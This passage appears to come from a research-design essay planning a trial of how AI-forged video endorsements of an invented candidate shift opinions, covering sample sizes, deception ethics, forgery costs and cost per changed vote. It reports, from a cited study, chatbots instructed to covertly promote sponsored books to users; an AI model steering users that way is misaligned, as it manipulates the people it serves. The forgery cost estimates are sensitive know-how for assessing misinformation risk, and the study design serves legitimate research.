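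The endorsement premium over the message alone is 2.5 points for the genuine endorser and 2 points for the synthetic one, a forgery gap of half a point. The stranger adds half a point to the message, which suggests that 1.5 points of the synthetic premium come from who the endorser is and the other half point from having a speaker at all. The label removes 1.5 points of the synthetic premium.

The feed matters because it lets people scroll past the post, as they could in real life. Researchers record how long each participant stays on the post, but they should compare everyone in each group, including those who scrolled past. A famous face may stop people who would have ignored a stranger, so the groups would no longer be alike if researchers dropped everyone who scrolled past.

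Participants should also be able to look things up. In the Google DeepMind experiments, participants could not leave the browser window, so they could not discover that some of the organisations were invented. In a trial of forgeries, the same restriction would remove one of the main defences against them. A search box inside the feed could return prepared pages, including local news that does not mention the endorsement.

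### Choices, money and memory

Researchers should not ask participants how persuasive they found the video. Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely match a message's real effect, and criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on them when it assessed its o1 model.

Besides rating the candidates, participants should say which one they would vote for and decide how much of a small bonus to donate to either campaign. Messages that change opinions do not always change behaviour, so the trial should measure both.

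Testing with a product makes it easier to give people a real choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot, then let them keep the book or take $1. In a pilot, almost everyone took the money when the offer was $2. At $1, about 35% kept the book, which left room for the share to rise or fall.

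With the search engine, 22.4% of people chose a book that the researchers had secretly marked as sponsored, compared with 61.2% of people who used a chatbot told to promote those books. But the share who kept their book instead of taking the money did not differ significantly between groups. A trial that recorded only which product people picked would not show how little some of them valued it.

An endorsement of a product can also be sincere, because the endorser can try a real notebook or snack sold under an invented brand and record the endorsement only if they like it. Nobody can truly support a candidate who does not exist, so even the "genuine" recording of an endorsement for one is a performance.

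Several weeks later, participants rate the candidates again and say who they remember endorsing each one. They also rate the endorser again, having done so at the start in a list of public figures. Comparing the two ratings shows whether a forgery damages the endorser's reputation.

### How many participants

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect and on how much the ratings vary. The standard formula for each group is

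$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times15^2\times2.8^2}{2^2}\approx880$$

The smallest effect, *δ*, is 2 points. The residual SD, *σ*, is 15 points and measures the variation that remains after the researchers account for each person's first rating. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *δ*.

Showing that genuine and synthetic endorsements have practically the same effect takes many more people. An equivalence test with a margin, *Δ*, of 1 point needs

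$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.645+1.282)^2}{\Delta^2}=\frac{2\times15^2\times2.927^2}{1^2}\approx3{,}850$$

in each of those two groups. The Utah deepfake study had only about 158 per video.

A residual SD of 15 is plausible if the ratings have an SD of 25 and people's first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.8. In the eight-week chatbot trial by Velez and colleagues, the residual SD was about 0.45 of the full SD, by a rough calculation from their standard error, which would be 11 points here. But their participants had existing opinions about a real policy, and opinions of a candidate they have just read about may be less stable. A pilot would settle the figure, which matters a great deal:

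| Residual SD | To detect a 2-point premium | To detect a 1-point premium | To show equivalence within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 880 | 3,530 | 3,850 |
| 20 | 1,570 | 6,280 | 6,850 |
| 25 | 2,450 | 9,810 | 10,700 |

The trial needs 11,220 people, with 3,850 in each of the genuine and synthetic groups and 880 in each of the other four. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues reported for Prolific, the first session would cost about $27,000, excluding the endorsers and the videos.

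The follow-up needs a larger starting sample. Only 3,412 of the 5,198 participants in Chen and colleagues' first experiment answered again after five weeks. If the same share returned, researchers would have to start with about 17,100 people to keep the same precision at the follow-up.

The 1-point margin is also generous. If the genuine premium is 2 points, a synthetic endorser could lose almost half of it and still count as equivalent. A margin of half a point would take about 15,400 people in each of the two groups. The calculation assumes the true gap is zero. If the gap were half a point, a trial with 3,850 people in each group would have about a 42% chance of showing equivalence within 1 point.

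Adding participants does not reduce the error that comes from testing too few endorsers. If the premium varies between endorsers with an SD of 2 points, an estimate based on one endorser could differ from the average across endorsers by about 4 points in either direction, however many people took part. With 16 endorsers, that margin falls to about 1 point.

### Deceiving the participants

The trial involves deceiving participants, because a warning about fakes would change how they respond. Amacher and colleagues told their participants that the study was about how people form opinions after watching short videos, and revealed its real purpose after measuring the effect. A more open approach is to tell everyone beforehand that the researchers will withhold some information until the end. This might make people more suspicious, but it would do so in every group.

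Using an invented candidate keeps the deception away from real elections. Researchers should also protect the endorsers by letting them approve every script and see the synthetic copy before anyone else does, and by deleting the models of their faces and voices after the study. A participant could still film the screen and post the clip, but it would show the endorser supporting someone who is not on any ballot.

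Participants need a full explanation at the end of the study, because some people continue to rely on a video after learning that it is fake. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs through a video, written text and a compulsory quiz. Researchers should also pay everyone their full bonus, whatever they chose to donate, and let people change their choice of product. When Salvi and colleagues offered this second choice, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by about 1 point in the search group.

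The follow-up can measure how long the deception lasts only if participants have not yet learned the truth. But if researchers wait five weeks to tell them, participants hold a false belief in the meantime, and those who drop out may never hear the truth. One compromise is to keep the delay to two weeks and send the explanation to everyone, including people who did not return. An ethics board might accept this for an invented candidate for local office, but it should not accept it for a fake medicine.

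### Objections to the trial

Studies with invented candidates probably overestimate the effect of endorsements, because a voter who knows almost nothing else about a candidate has to rely on the endorser. Oprah Winfrey's book club similarly helped obscure titles far more than popular ones. Researchers can test this by giving half of the participants only a name and a photograph, and telling the other half the candidate's party, record and policies. The endorsement's effect on the second half would be a better guide to a presidential election, and its effect on the first half to a contest for county judge. But to detect a 2-point difference between the two effects, researchers would need about 3,530 people in each group they compare.

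The endorsers may also be unrepresentative. Superstars and party leaders are unlikely to let a study fake their endorsements, so the volunteers may be local athletes or retired politicians whom people trust less. That would make the measured premium too small. But unlike Swift, volunteers would not denounce the fake, which would make the premium too large. To test this, researchers could show some participants a denial from the endorser later in the feed. They could also check whether the premium rises with participants' trust in the endorser, but extrapolating to someone as famous as Swift would be a guess.

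Replacing the human participants with AI models would cost very little, but for now simulations are better suited to finding faults in the questionnaire than to estimating the effect. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 changed the opinions of 63.1% of human participants and 93.7% of simulated ones. The lab suggests that simulations could still be useful after correction, because the results followed a similar trend across models. But for the nine models in both tests, the human and simulated rankings agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. GPT-4o came eighth with human participants and second with simulated ones. The tests also used arguments instead of endorsers.

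### What the AI adds

Comparing the six groups shows how well a synthetic endorsement works, but not how much of the effect requires AI. To measure that, the researchers also need forgeries made without AI. They should compare an AI-made picture with an edited photograph, and a cloned voice with a human impersonator reading the same script. Plain text, such as a post that falsely says the endorser backs the candidate, is a useful baseline for every format. If the trial can include only one extra group, it should be the plain-text group.

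If plain text works as well as video, AI video adds little to the effect of each viewing, though it might still reach more people. Showing that their effects differ by less than 1 point would again require about 3,850 people in each group.

AI can also add to the risk by making forgeries cheaper, which is what the scale test measures. People with ordinary computer skills make endorsements by each method, using only the volunteers' likenesses and the invented candidate. They work on a closed system and post nothing. Other people, who do not know how each item was made, judge whether it is good enough to use. The cost per usable item is

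$$P=\frac{\text{fees per attempt}+\text{wage}\times\text{time per attempt}}{\text{share of attempts that are usable}}$$

The next table uses invented figures and a wage of $20 an hour.

| Method | Fees per attempt | Time per attempt | Usable share | Cost per usable item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | $0 | 2 minutes | 100% | $0.67 |
| Edited photograph | $0 | 40 minutes | 80% | $16.67 |
| Impersonator | $50 | 30 minutes | 50% | $120.00 |
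| AI video | $3 | 6 minutes | 25% | $20.00 |

In this example, the AI video is much cheaper than the impersonator and slightly more expensive than the photograph, but it takes 24 minutes of human time per usable item instead of 50. That saves more than 400 hours for someone who wants 1,000 different endorsers. Testers should therefore report time and money separately. They can publish both without describing the workflow in enough detail for a forger to copy it.

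The scale test does not cover the cost of finding an audience, for which advertising prices are a better source.

### From the results to a cost

The scale test measures the cost of making an item, which goes into the formula for the cost per changed mind. The trial's comparison between the synthetic endorser and no message can replace the formula's entire denominator, because it already includes people who scrolled past, did not believe the video or turned against the candidate. Multiplying the trial result by the share of people who believed the video would count disbelief twice.

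The formula requires the share of people who change their choice, not the average change in ratings. Suppose the synthetic endorsement raises the candidate's share of the vote in the trial by 2 percentage points. If a forger shows a video that cost $20 to make to a million people at 2 cents each, each extra vote intention would cost about $1. This assumes people respond to the video in a real feed as they did in the imitation one. If 14% of the effect carried over, the median estimate of Chen and colleagues' experts for a video advertisement, the cost would be about $7. At their lowest estimate of 1%, it would be about $100.

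The same calculation can be used to estimate what AI contributes. If a false claim in plain text raised the share by 1.5 points, each extra vote intention in the trial would cost about $1.33. The AI video would have cut that cost by a quarter, but plain text alone would have produced three-quarters of the video's effect.

A trial designed around ratings would leave these costs very uncertain, because a choice between two candidates carries less information than a rating out of 100. With 3,850 people in the synthetic group and 880 who saw no message, the 95% interval around a 2-point gain would run from about −1.7 to 5.7 points. The cost before any discount could then be as low as 35 cents, with no upper limit because the interval includes zero. To detect a 2-point gain in vote share reliably, the researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group, or fewer if participants' first choices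 predicted their final ones well.
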